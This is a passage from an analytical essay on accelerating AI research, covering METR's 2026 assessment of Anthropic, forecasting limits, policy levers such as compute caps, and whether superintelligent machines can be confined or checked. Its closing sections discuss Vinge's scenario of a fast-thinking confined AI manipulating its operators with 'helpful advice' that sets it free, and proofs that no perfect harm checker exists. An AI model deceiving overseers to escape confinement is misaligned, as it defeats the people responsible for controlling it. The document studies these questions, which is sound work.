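The most direct evidence of how fast the loop is running comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied test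 scores for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

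METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level. People were still in charge, and staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did little research on its own.

The twofold figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. METR said the lower number might arise because the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also worried that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025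 had been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. But it had also seen signs that some growth rates were still rising, and that the index sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

The scale is also a problem. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is wrong. An index can rank models in the right order even if a ten-point gain at the top represents a different amount of improvement from a ten-point gain at the bottom, so whether progress is "twice as fast" depends partly on the index.

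Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi adds that someone who saw only the released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but the unreleased models make that argument very hard to defend. A regulator who tracked only released models could therefore have missed the acceleration.

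Acceleration does not necessarily lead to further acceleration. A company can double its pace once and then stay at the new speed, and Ord shows that we cannot tell from measurements over a limited period whether an explosion will follow.

#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal but not the evidence itself. It admitted that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

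Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster and worsen the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable and would apply to almost any detailed public measurement of the loop. But it also leaves Anthropic to decide what the public may learn about how fast the company is moving.

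In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic added that it seemed plausible the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording wasn't false, but "about 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

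### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, though they disagreed widely about its timing and speed. Researchers at frontier companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but people who expect an explosion may also be more likely to take such jobs.

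The study is better evidence of how informed people reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

Of the 20 participants who said clearly what they expected companies to do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half thought companies would keep it to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Many pointed out that a release would help competitors. Ten also mentioned the shortage of compute, because chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But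 keeping a model private brings in neither the revenue nor the investors that companies need. The participants were split over fixed "red lines" for AI capability, but almost all favoured measures to make the companies more transparent.

### The case that the loop will stall

The feedback loop could stall even if AI has doubled the pace of research. When AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. If coding takes half of a researcher's day, an AI that codes instantly makes the researcher at most twice as fast.

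The same is true of a whole generation of models. Suppose a generation takes 12 months, with eight spent on research and four on a training run that uses a fixed number of chips. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the generation still takes almost five months. Even if the research takes no time, the training run takes four. The number of chips also limits experiments. A company with a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips has only a hundredth as much compute per researcher, so most of their ideas have to wait to be tested.

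Anthropic's figures may show something like this. Staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. If both numbers were right, and extra productivity worked like extra researchers, λ would be only about 0.28, and research would explode only if the difficulty of finding ideas rose very slowly. But this calculation is unreliable, because METR considered the twelvefold figure very weak evidence. It came from informal polls that staff answered with little effort.

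People are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's (2026) update on an early 2025 trial reports that software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR warned that the speed-up could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the later trial. Both trials also used AI that is now well out of date. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

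Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues in the other direction. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to this figure, accounting for coding being only part of the job, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is a strong assumption when code takes almost no effort to write.

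#### Messy work

A second reason to expect a stall is that AI is worse at the parts of research that nobody can check automatically. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well for choosing a research direction, where the answer may take a year to appear and may still be unclear.

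Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on some work of this kind, including designing new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Since designing evaluations is part of AI research, the models' failure at it is a fairly direct sign that AI cannot yet run the whole loop. McCandlish similarly read METR's earlier study as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

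Ord's analysis supports the worry. He notes that an AI's efficiency could rise without limit while it stayed weak at tasks that have no checkable answer. If building a better successor requires those tasks, the loop slows to the speed at which people can do them.

#### Slow tests

Some knowledge comes only from experiments that take time, however clever the experimenter is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this by treating intelligence as the chance of picking out a productive idea instead of choosing one at random. Testing an idea takes the same time for everyone. Suppose one idea in ten is productive. A researcher who spots a productive idea 90 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds on 91 percent of tests. One who spots it 10 percent of the time succeeds on 19 percent, so the better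 researcher is nearly five times as fast. The advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, but it never exceeds ninefold, the ratio of 90 to 10.

In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that chose ideas perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in the physical world, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick, as in software. So intelligence can give a large advantage over rivals without making progress fast in absolute terms.

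However, the ceiling partly results from the model's assumptions. A more intelligent system might design one experiment that settles ten questions, run many tests in parallel or replace some of them with calculation. Luuk also accepts that the limits are much weaker in purely digital work, and most AI research is digital. His argument is a stronger reason to expect delays in what a superintelligence could do with new drugs or materials, or in a loop that depends on new chip factories, than in the software loop.

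#### Replies to the sceptics

Training took four months in the example above however fast the research went, but research can shorten training too. If AI finds a method that needs half the compute, the same chips finish in half the time. Ord discusses work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) on AI systems that repeatedly speed up the training of their successors. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, but that minimum may be much shorter than today's training time. A company can also improve a model after pretraining, without starting again. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better and waste less compute.

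METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the best available answer to the sceptics, since METR had internal data that they lack. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

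People can keep doing the messy work while AI does the rest. If judgement takes up a tenth of researchers' time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research still goes ten times faster, which is the speed-up Ord considers dangerous. The sceptics' arguments are therefore strong against endless acceleration but much weaker against a burst of very fast progress. To rule out such a burst, the sceptics would need to show that the slow parts make up a large share of research and will stay slow, which the evidence from 2026 does not show.

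### Where an outside limit could act

Anything that slows the loop naturally is also a place where a government or a company could slow it on purpose. Three stand out.

- **Compute.** In the research model above, a limit on compute lowers the pace but does not change r. With λ at 0.6, halving the compute cuts the speed of progress by about a third. If r is above 1, the explosion still comes, but takes about one and a half times as long. A fixed limit also matters less as software improves, because the same chips can then do the work of more AI researchers. But if experiments and training runs are the real bottleneck, the model understates what a limit on compute would do. So the sceptics' main argument, if it is right, is also good news for anyone who wants to slow the loop by restricting chips.

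- **Generation time.** A rule that kept generations from getting shorter than some minimum, for example by requiring a waiting period before a new model could help with research, would limit how quickly the gains compound. A fixed delay costs a fast system proportionally more than a slow one. When Luuk added mandatory authorisation steps to his digital simulation, a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Enforcing a minimum requires knowing what the generation times are, and Ord suggests making frontier companies report them, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Quicker loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, could continue during the wait.

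- **The use of new models in research.** Suppose a company may build and sell better models but has to do its research with an old one. With compute fixed, research labour then stops growing, and the exponent falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas are getting harder to find. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r drops from 1.2 to 0.6. Progress continues, but it cannot explode. In this model, a limit on use lowers the returns to research themselves, which a limit on compute does not. It is probably also the hardest to enforce, because a regulator could learn which model wrote a piece of training code only from the company's own records.

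## What the analogy with weather forecasting shows and where it fails

Limits on compute or generation time can slow the loop only if somebody can impose them. Vinge thought competition would leave nobody able to. If he was right, an intelligence explosion may be something like a hurricane, which nobody can stop but forecasters can predict early enough for people to board up their windows.

Comparing an intelligence explosion to the weather implies both that nobody can control it and that somebody can forecast it. Both are true of the weather, at least for the next week or so. But nobody has established that an intelligence explosion can't be controlled, and the forecasts so far give little support to the idea that it can be predicted.

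### Von Neumann on weather and technology

*Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), which Fortune magazine published in June, discusses weather control and runaway technology. Von Neumann, whose remark about an "essential singularity" Vinge later quoted, expected people to gain control of the weather but not to succeed in forbidding technologies. His view was closer to the reverse of the comparison described above.

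Von Neumann reasoned that nobody can change how much sunlight reaches the Earth, but the share that the Earth keeps depends on small things. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the stratosphere for about three years, and he estimated that if it had stayed for fifteen, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit. In his view, people could warm a region by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over its ice, for roughly what it cost to build the railways. He thought the main difficulty was predicting the effects in detail, but he believed science was quickly approaching the point where it could. He expected large interventions within a few decades, perhaps including the weakening of hurricanes.

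He was much more pessimistic about banning dangerous technologies. He argued that the sciences are so intertwined that permanently suppressing one branch would mean ending technological progress. He also thought that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that even military secrecy works for perhaps five years. A ban would need worldwide enforcement, but an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled the conflicts that made the ban necessary. His main objection was that forbidding invention went against the spirit of the industrial age, so people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

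The point about enforcement is better than anything in Vinge's paragraph on bans, because it explains why states that want a ban might still fail to get one. But von Neumann was looking for a permanent solution. Someone who only wants time for safety research might be delighted with five years. He also predicted that once people could control the climate, they would exploit it, whereas governments later signed a treaty against using the weather as a weapon. (It probably helped that the weapons barely worked.)

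He instead recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which is different from forecasting a storm and waiting for it. He thought that nobody could predict the political effects of new technology and that most first guesses about them were wrong, so people would have to keep steering as they went.

That advice depends on having time to decide. Von Neumann observed that faster technology had mostly enlarged the area an operation affected rather than shortened the operation, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. AI systems that do AI research would remove much of that limit. In a separate article on atomic defence, he wrote that a defender must not only have an answer to each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks but also be able to use it almost as soon as the trick appears.

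### Why weather forecasts run out

In 1961, six years after the essay, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the reason prediction would remain so difficult. He restarted a computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run, typing in 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two had nothing in common. Such a system is chaotic, meaning that it obeys fixed laws but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially.

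If the initial error is E₀, the error after a time t is roughly E₀e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that its users can tolerate, E_max. This happens at the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(E_max / E₀)

Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day, and a forecast remains useful until its error has grown a hundredfold. The horizon is then about 13 days. If new satellites make the initial measurements ten times more accurate, the horizon grows by ln(10)/λ, or 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days.

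*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this by repeatedly squaring a number and subtracting 1.9, which a pocket calculator can do. If the number is an object's position in metres and each step takes a second, an error of a ten-billionth of a metre in the first measurement means predictions hold for only about 44 seconds. In a related test, which counted a prediction as wrong once it was off by more than 50 percent, making the measurement a million times more precise extended the period of accurate prediction from 49 seconds to 74.

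The atmosphere is especially hard to predict because the smallest errors grow fastest. An error about one thundercloud can double within hours or less, while an error about a pressure system the size of a continent takes days to double. Each gain in precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the last, and no amount of precision can extend it indefinitely. The paper cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data become.

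Forecasters can estimate how uncertain their forecasts are. Since the early 1990s, the large weather centres have used ensemble forecasts, in which they run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting points that all fit the measurements. If a storm reaches the coast in 40 of 50 runs, forecasters put the chance at about 80 percent. If the predicted storm tracks scatter across the ocean, they know not to trust any single run very much.

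### What became of weather control

In 1947 American researchers dropped dry ice into a hurricane that was heading out to sea. The hurricane turned round and struck Georgia. It had probably begun to turn already, but many people blamed the experiment. From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury seeded hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them. Winds fell by up to 30 percent on some days, but researchers later found that hurricanes often weaken in the same way without seeding.

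Smaller attempts to change the weather have worked better. In Idaho in 2017, researchers watched on radar as snow formed along the path of a cloud-seeding aircraft. But nobody can make rain fall from a clear sky or turn a hurricane back.

Part of Stormfury's problem was that each hurricane happens only once, so researchers could not see what it would have done without seeding. Anyone who tries to slow AI development will have the same problem. If progress slows after a new rule, the rule may have worked, or the easy discoveries may have run out.

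Attempts to control the weather had disappointing results, but meanwhile people were changing the climate without trying. Von Neumann had already noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Nobody can use carbon dioxide to choose the weather on a given day, but enough of it changes the average for decades. I think this is the most useful part of the comparison for policy, because a limit on compute might similarly lower the average pace of AI progress even if nobody could predict the month of any given advance.

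### Controlling a chaotic system with small pushes

Chaos makes control harder because tiny differences have large effects later, which ruins forecasts. But in 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke of the University of Maryland showed that a controller can exploit this same sensitivity, and so may need only tiny pushes.

The equation above is a good example. One number, about −0.9663, stays the same when you square it and subtract 1.9. It is unstable, though, because any small distance from it nearly doubles at each step. Suppose the current number is −0.95. Without intervention, the next will be −0.9975, about twice as far away. But if a controller subtracts 1.8688 instead of 1.9 for that one step, the next number is −0.9663. This change of less than 2 percent brings the system to the unstable number, and even smaller corrections can keep it there. Experimenters soon used similar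 methods to control a vibrating magnetic ribbon and tissue from a rabbit's heart.

The method needs frequent readings. If the controller measures the system only at every tenth step, an error of 0.001 grows more than 700-fold between readings, and a small push can no longer correct it. The controller also has to wait until the system comes near the target, know how the system responds to pushes there, and have no rivals pushing the other way.

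The atmosphere is too large and too thinly measured to steer. AI development is in some ways easier to steer, since a company can delay a training run or reallocate its chips with a single decision. Measurement is still a weakness, because METR needed 11 weeks to estimate the pace of development at a single company.

The possibility of steering a chaotic system with small pushes also weakens an argument that chaos will keep superintelligence harmless. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* defines intelligence largely as the ability to predict the future and plan for it. It concludes that machines may end up only marginally better than people at planning, because vast gains in computing bring only small gains in foresight. In the paper's experiment, the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 half-played games. Once it was searching more than roughly half a million positions, doubling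 that number changed its choice only about 5 percent of the time.

But an agent that can act repeatedly does not need to predict far ahead, because it can correct its course at each step, as the controller does in the example. A modest advantage may be enough to cause trouble if it recurs in every contest. The paper concedes that a program able to predict share prices five seconds sooner than its rivals could dominate trading, and that choosing a better move 5 percent of the time would win 60 to 70 percent of chess games.

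### Is the loop chaotic?

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere quite well but are unsure about its starting state. With an intelligence explosion, roughly the reverse is true, because we know more about the current state of AI than about the rules by which it would develop.

In the simple growth model from the last section, dA/dt = kA^r, a mistake about the starting point has a limited effect on the predicted date of the singularity. At r = 2, overestimating current capability by 10 percent makes the predicted time until the singularity about 9 percent too short. In Lorenz's weather simulation, by contrast, a difference in the fourth decimal place eventually produced a completely different forecast.

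A mistake about r, the returns to research, is much more serious. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year, and researchers measure r as 1.1, give or take 0.1. If the true value is 1.2, the singularity comes in under eight years. If it is 1.1, it takes about 15 years, and if it is 1, it never comes. Measuring r ten times more precisely would narrow the range to between about 13.5 and 16.5 years. So if the model is right, better measurement would improve forecasts of the explosion far more than it improves weather forecasts. This is a fairly strong reason to make companies report what they know.

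Unfortunately, the model may be wrong. Ord considers a general version, dA/dt = f(A), in which f can be any positive function of capability. The time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from today's capability to infinity

and there is a singularity only if this integral is finite. That depends on f at every level of capability, including levels that no system has reached. Slow growth over the range that researchers can measure might give way to extreme growth above it, or the reverse.

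Similar-looking functions can also behave very differently. If f(A) is A log(A), capability grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date, whereas if f(A) is A^1.001, it reaches infinity by a finite date. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. People could mistake this for the approach to a singularity, but the pattern never produces one if it continues steadily.

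Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and he suggests also watching how the returns change and how far generation times can fall. But he warns that measurements of intelligence are rough, while the behaviour of these models near the borderline depends on very fine differences.

For most purposes, a government needs to know whether research will advance faster than it can respond in the next year or two, not whether growth will lead to a singularity. In the example with rising monthly rates, capability would grow about 300-fold in the first year without ever reaching a singularity. The short-term question is easier to answer, though still not easy.

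### Forecasts that change what happens

Developers, investors and governments read AI forecasts, and how they respond affects whether the forecasts come true, whereas a hurricane forecast does not change the hurricane's path.

A forecast that an intelligence explosion is a year away might lead governments to restrict training. It might also lead a company to hurry to be first, or lead investors to fund the company. Someone who publishes the forecast as a warning can't be sure which reaction will be stronger.

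In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that forecasters can often allow for the effects of publishing a forecast and still be correct. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion by some date is 60 percent if nobody reacts, and every 10 points in the published forecast make people cautious enough to lower the real chance by 5 points. Publishing a forecast of 60 percent would then lower the real chance to 30 percent, making the forecast wrong, while publishing 40 percent would lower it to 40 percent, as forecast.

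This works only if people react smoothly. Suppose instead that governments ignore any forecast below 50 percent and clamp down hard on anything higher, which cuts the real chance to 10 percent. Publishing 60 percent then makes the truth 10 percent, and publishing 10 percent makes it 60. No number that the forecaster could publish would be correct. (Real governments are probably somewhere in between, and nobody knows their reaction in advance with anything like this precision.)

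Forecasters can allow for people's reactions by predicting what will happen if nobody deliberately slows development. Such a forecast can be useful even if it persuades people to slow development, just as repairing a bridge doesn't disprove a warning that it would collapse without repairs. But if people do slow development, nobody can check whether the forecast was accurate.

In *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that nobody can forecast AI, even in the limited, hedged way that people forecast things they understand fairly well. He regards stories about a coming singularity as thought experiments, which can help people think but become harmful when policymakers treat them as predictions and rearrange the world around them. People then interpret the present only as a step towards one imagined future and stop discussing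 other possible futures.

This is a good criticism of anyone who treats 2027 as a fixed date. But a government that ignores all such forecasts still has to plan for something, and planning for AI to progress at its old pace is also a bet on one future. Planning for several futures is a better response to Farrell's worry.

His point about choice weakens the storm analogy more. Every turn of the loop currently involves people who raise money, allocate chips and decide to start a training run, whereas a hurricane involves no such decisions. The analogy better fits the position of a single company, which may be able to stop its own work but can only watch what its rivals do. The companies could still control the process together if they found a way to coordinate. The analogy would also become more accurate if AI systems took over the decisions about money, chips and training, and people could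 no longer take them back.

### Forecasting something that has never happened

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days can count how often it rained and adjust. No one has observed an intelligence explosion, so nobody can calibrate a forecast of one this way.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of an explosion by the end of 2027, another gives 10 percent, and you find them equally credible. If 2027 ends without one, the first forecaster's credibility falls only from 50 percent to about 31 percent. If they had instead given those same probabilities for rain on each of twenty unrelated days, and every day had been dry, the odds against the first forecaster would be about 11 million to one.

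Thezvi makes a similar point in *AI #194*, without the arithmetic. If the world is still normal at the end of 2027, he thinks people who warned about that year should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won. He expects some people to say the warnings discredit everyone who made them. He also warns against treating the predictions as assurances, and advises people to be ready for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029.

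Forecasters get some feedback from smaller events, such as test scores and the speed of research. They learned from such feedback in November 2026 that something was wrong with their expectations. According to thezvi, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had given only about a 4 percent chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported. The miss could be bad luck, but it is also a reason to doubt the model that produced the estimate.

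### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI research undergoes a runaway acceleration within a few years. The group's forecasts have since moved both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

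In April, however, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

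Part of that change came from new data. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability, and Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Impressed by a new model, he also cut his estimate of the task length an AI would have to reach to count as an Automated Coder, from three years to one. Hurricane forecasters don't usually have to make this second kind of revision, because they know where the coast is and only need to update their estimates of the storm's position.

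In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier. They admitted that the method based on task length had huge weaknesses, since it was unclear whether any finite length would correspond to fully automated coding. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, which made them somewhat more confident.

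The sharpest change came less than three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland's previous median had been around 2030. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

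The 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland and his colleagues hoped to make that assumption false by calling for a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They acknowledged that they had published quickly and that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

#### Other forecasts

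People who take the METR report seriously disagree about how much it should change forecasts. Thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. If no one tries to slow down, he would be surprised if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting, partly because they should have changed their minds months earlier. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such a short timeline as an outlier, and finds that most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

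Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises a further objection, that the influential forecasts rely on tests with clear right answers, which make AI look more capable than it is in ordinary work. It cites records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier and AI completes much shorter tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

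Naam's evidence is valuable because it comes from real work, but it includes little or no data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration caused the alarm, and companies may be moving at different speeds. His figures are a good reason to doubt that test scores can be extrapolated smoothly to superintelligence. They are a weaker reason to think that AI research is not accelerating, since a company might get a lot of help from AI that completes only short tasks.

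#### How far to trust the spread

This range of dates gives less reason than a weather ensemble would to expect the truth somewhere in the middle. A weather centre chooses its starting points to represent the errors in its measurements, and the runs do not influence one another. AI forecasters read each other's work and rely on much of the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues named the METR report as their biggest reason for changing their minds, and it prompted many other people to revise their dates in the same month. The agreement among these forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them are wrong if METR overestimated the acceleration.

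Weather forecasts usually become more accurate as a storm approaches, but there is no evidence yet that forecasts of an intelligence explosion do the same. Lifland's median moved about three years in the three months after the August update, so anyone who had relied on the earlier date would have had to redo their plans. The forecasts still give reason to take 2027 seriously, because even the doubters in that debate do not put the chance near zero. Thezvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

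## Whether the machines themselves can be kept under control

If people could reliably control the machines an intelligence explosion produces, a wrong forecast of its date would matter much less, because someone could tell the machines to stop. Decades before such machines were close, people already disagreed about whether anyone could control them.

### Confinement and rules

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected superhuman machines and thought them dangerous. But he argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could safely examine and use the machines' results if they confined the machines physically or bound them with rules. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", and in 1993 he rejected both confinement and rules.

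He argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner. He had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that also happened to set it free.

A machine that thinks faster than its operators has an advantage only while they leave it running. They could stop it after each answer and study the answer for a month, during which the machine would not think at all. But they would probably leave it running, because a machine that is switched off most of the time is not much use.

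Vinge distinguished fast thinking from a "strong" superhumanity that differs in kind, and he doubted that a very fast dog would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. The operators of a strongly superhuman machine might study its advice for a month and still not know whether it was safe to follow.

Vinge replies that the rules needed to make a machine safe also make it less able, and that competition will then lead people to choose the more dangerous machine.

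Either claim could be false. Some rules make a machine more valuable. For example, a bank would prefer an AI model that could not empty its customers' accounts. Even if safety does reduce ability, the size of the loss matters. Laws and lawsuits might easily persuade developers to accept a 5 percent loss of speed, but probably not a hundredfold loss. Vinge did not estimate the loss. The competitive claim also requires someone who is free to build the unrestricted machine, so it is a claim about who controls the development process.

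### Why no program can check every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to prove that confinement must fail. Its argument relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever finish running on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

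The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot affect anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T finishes. So it harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
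4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. Judging the machine would then require judging arbitrary programs.

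The result also depends on their definition of containment, which requires stopping a machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. The theorem rules out only a checker that never lets a harmful program through and never blocks a harmless one. A checker could still stop every harmful program by blocking everything, or by approving only the programs it can prove harmless, but it would sometimes block harmless programs too.

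This gives Vinge's technical claim some support. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that a gatekeeper using any finite set of rules will fail to approve some safe programs. But the result does not show that any of those programs would be useful. They might include the best AI researcher anyone could build, or only strange programs that nobody would want to run.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. (At a rate of one error per billion decisions, a machine that makes a billion decisions a day would still make about one error a day.) They point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't launch missiles. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say computability theory can't settle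 whether it would be.

A problem that no procedure can solve in general may still be solvable in a particular case, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as a program of its size can before it stops. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 tiny programs still had to be resolved to settle the five-state case. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

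### Programs that people build to be checkable

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected soon after the paper came out. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the paper's core argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a particular property. But engineers do not need to judge every program. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

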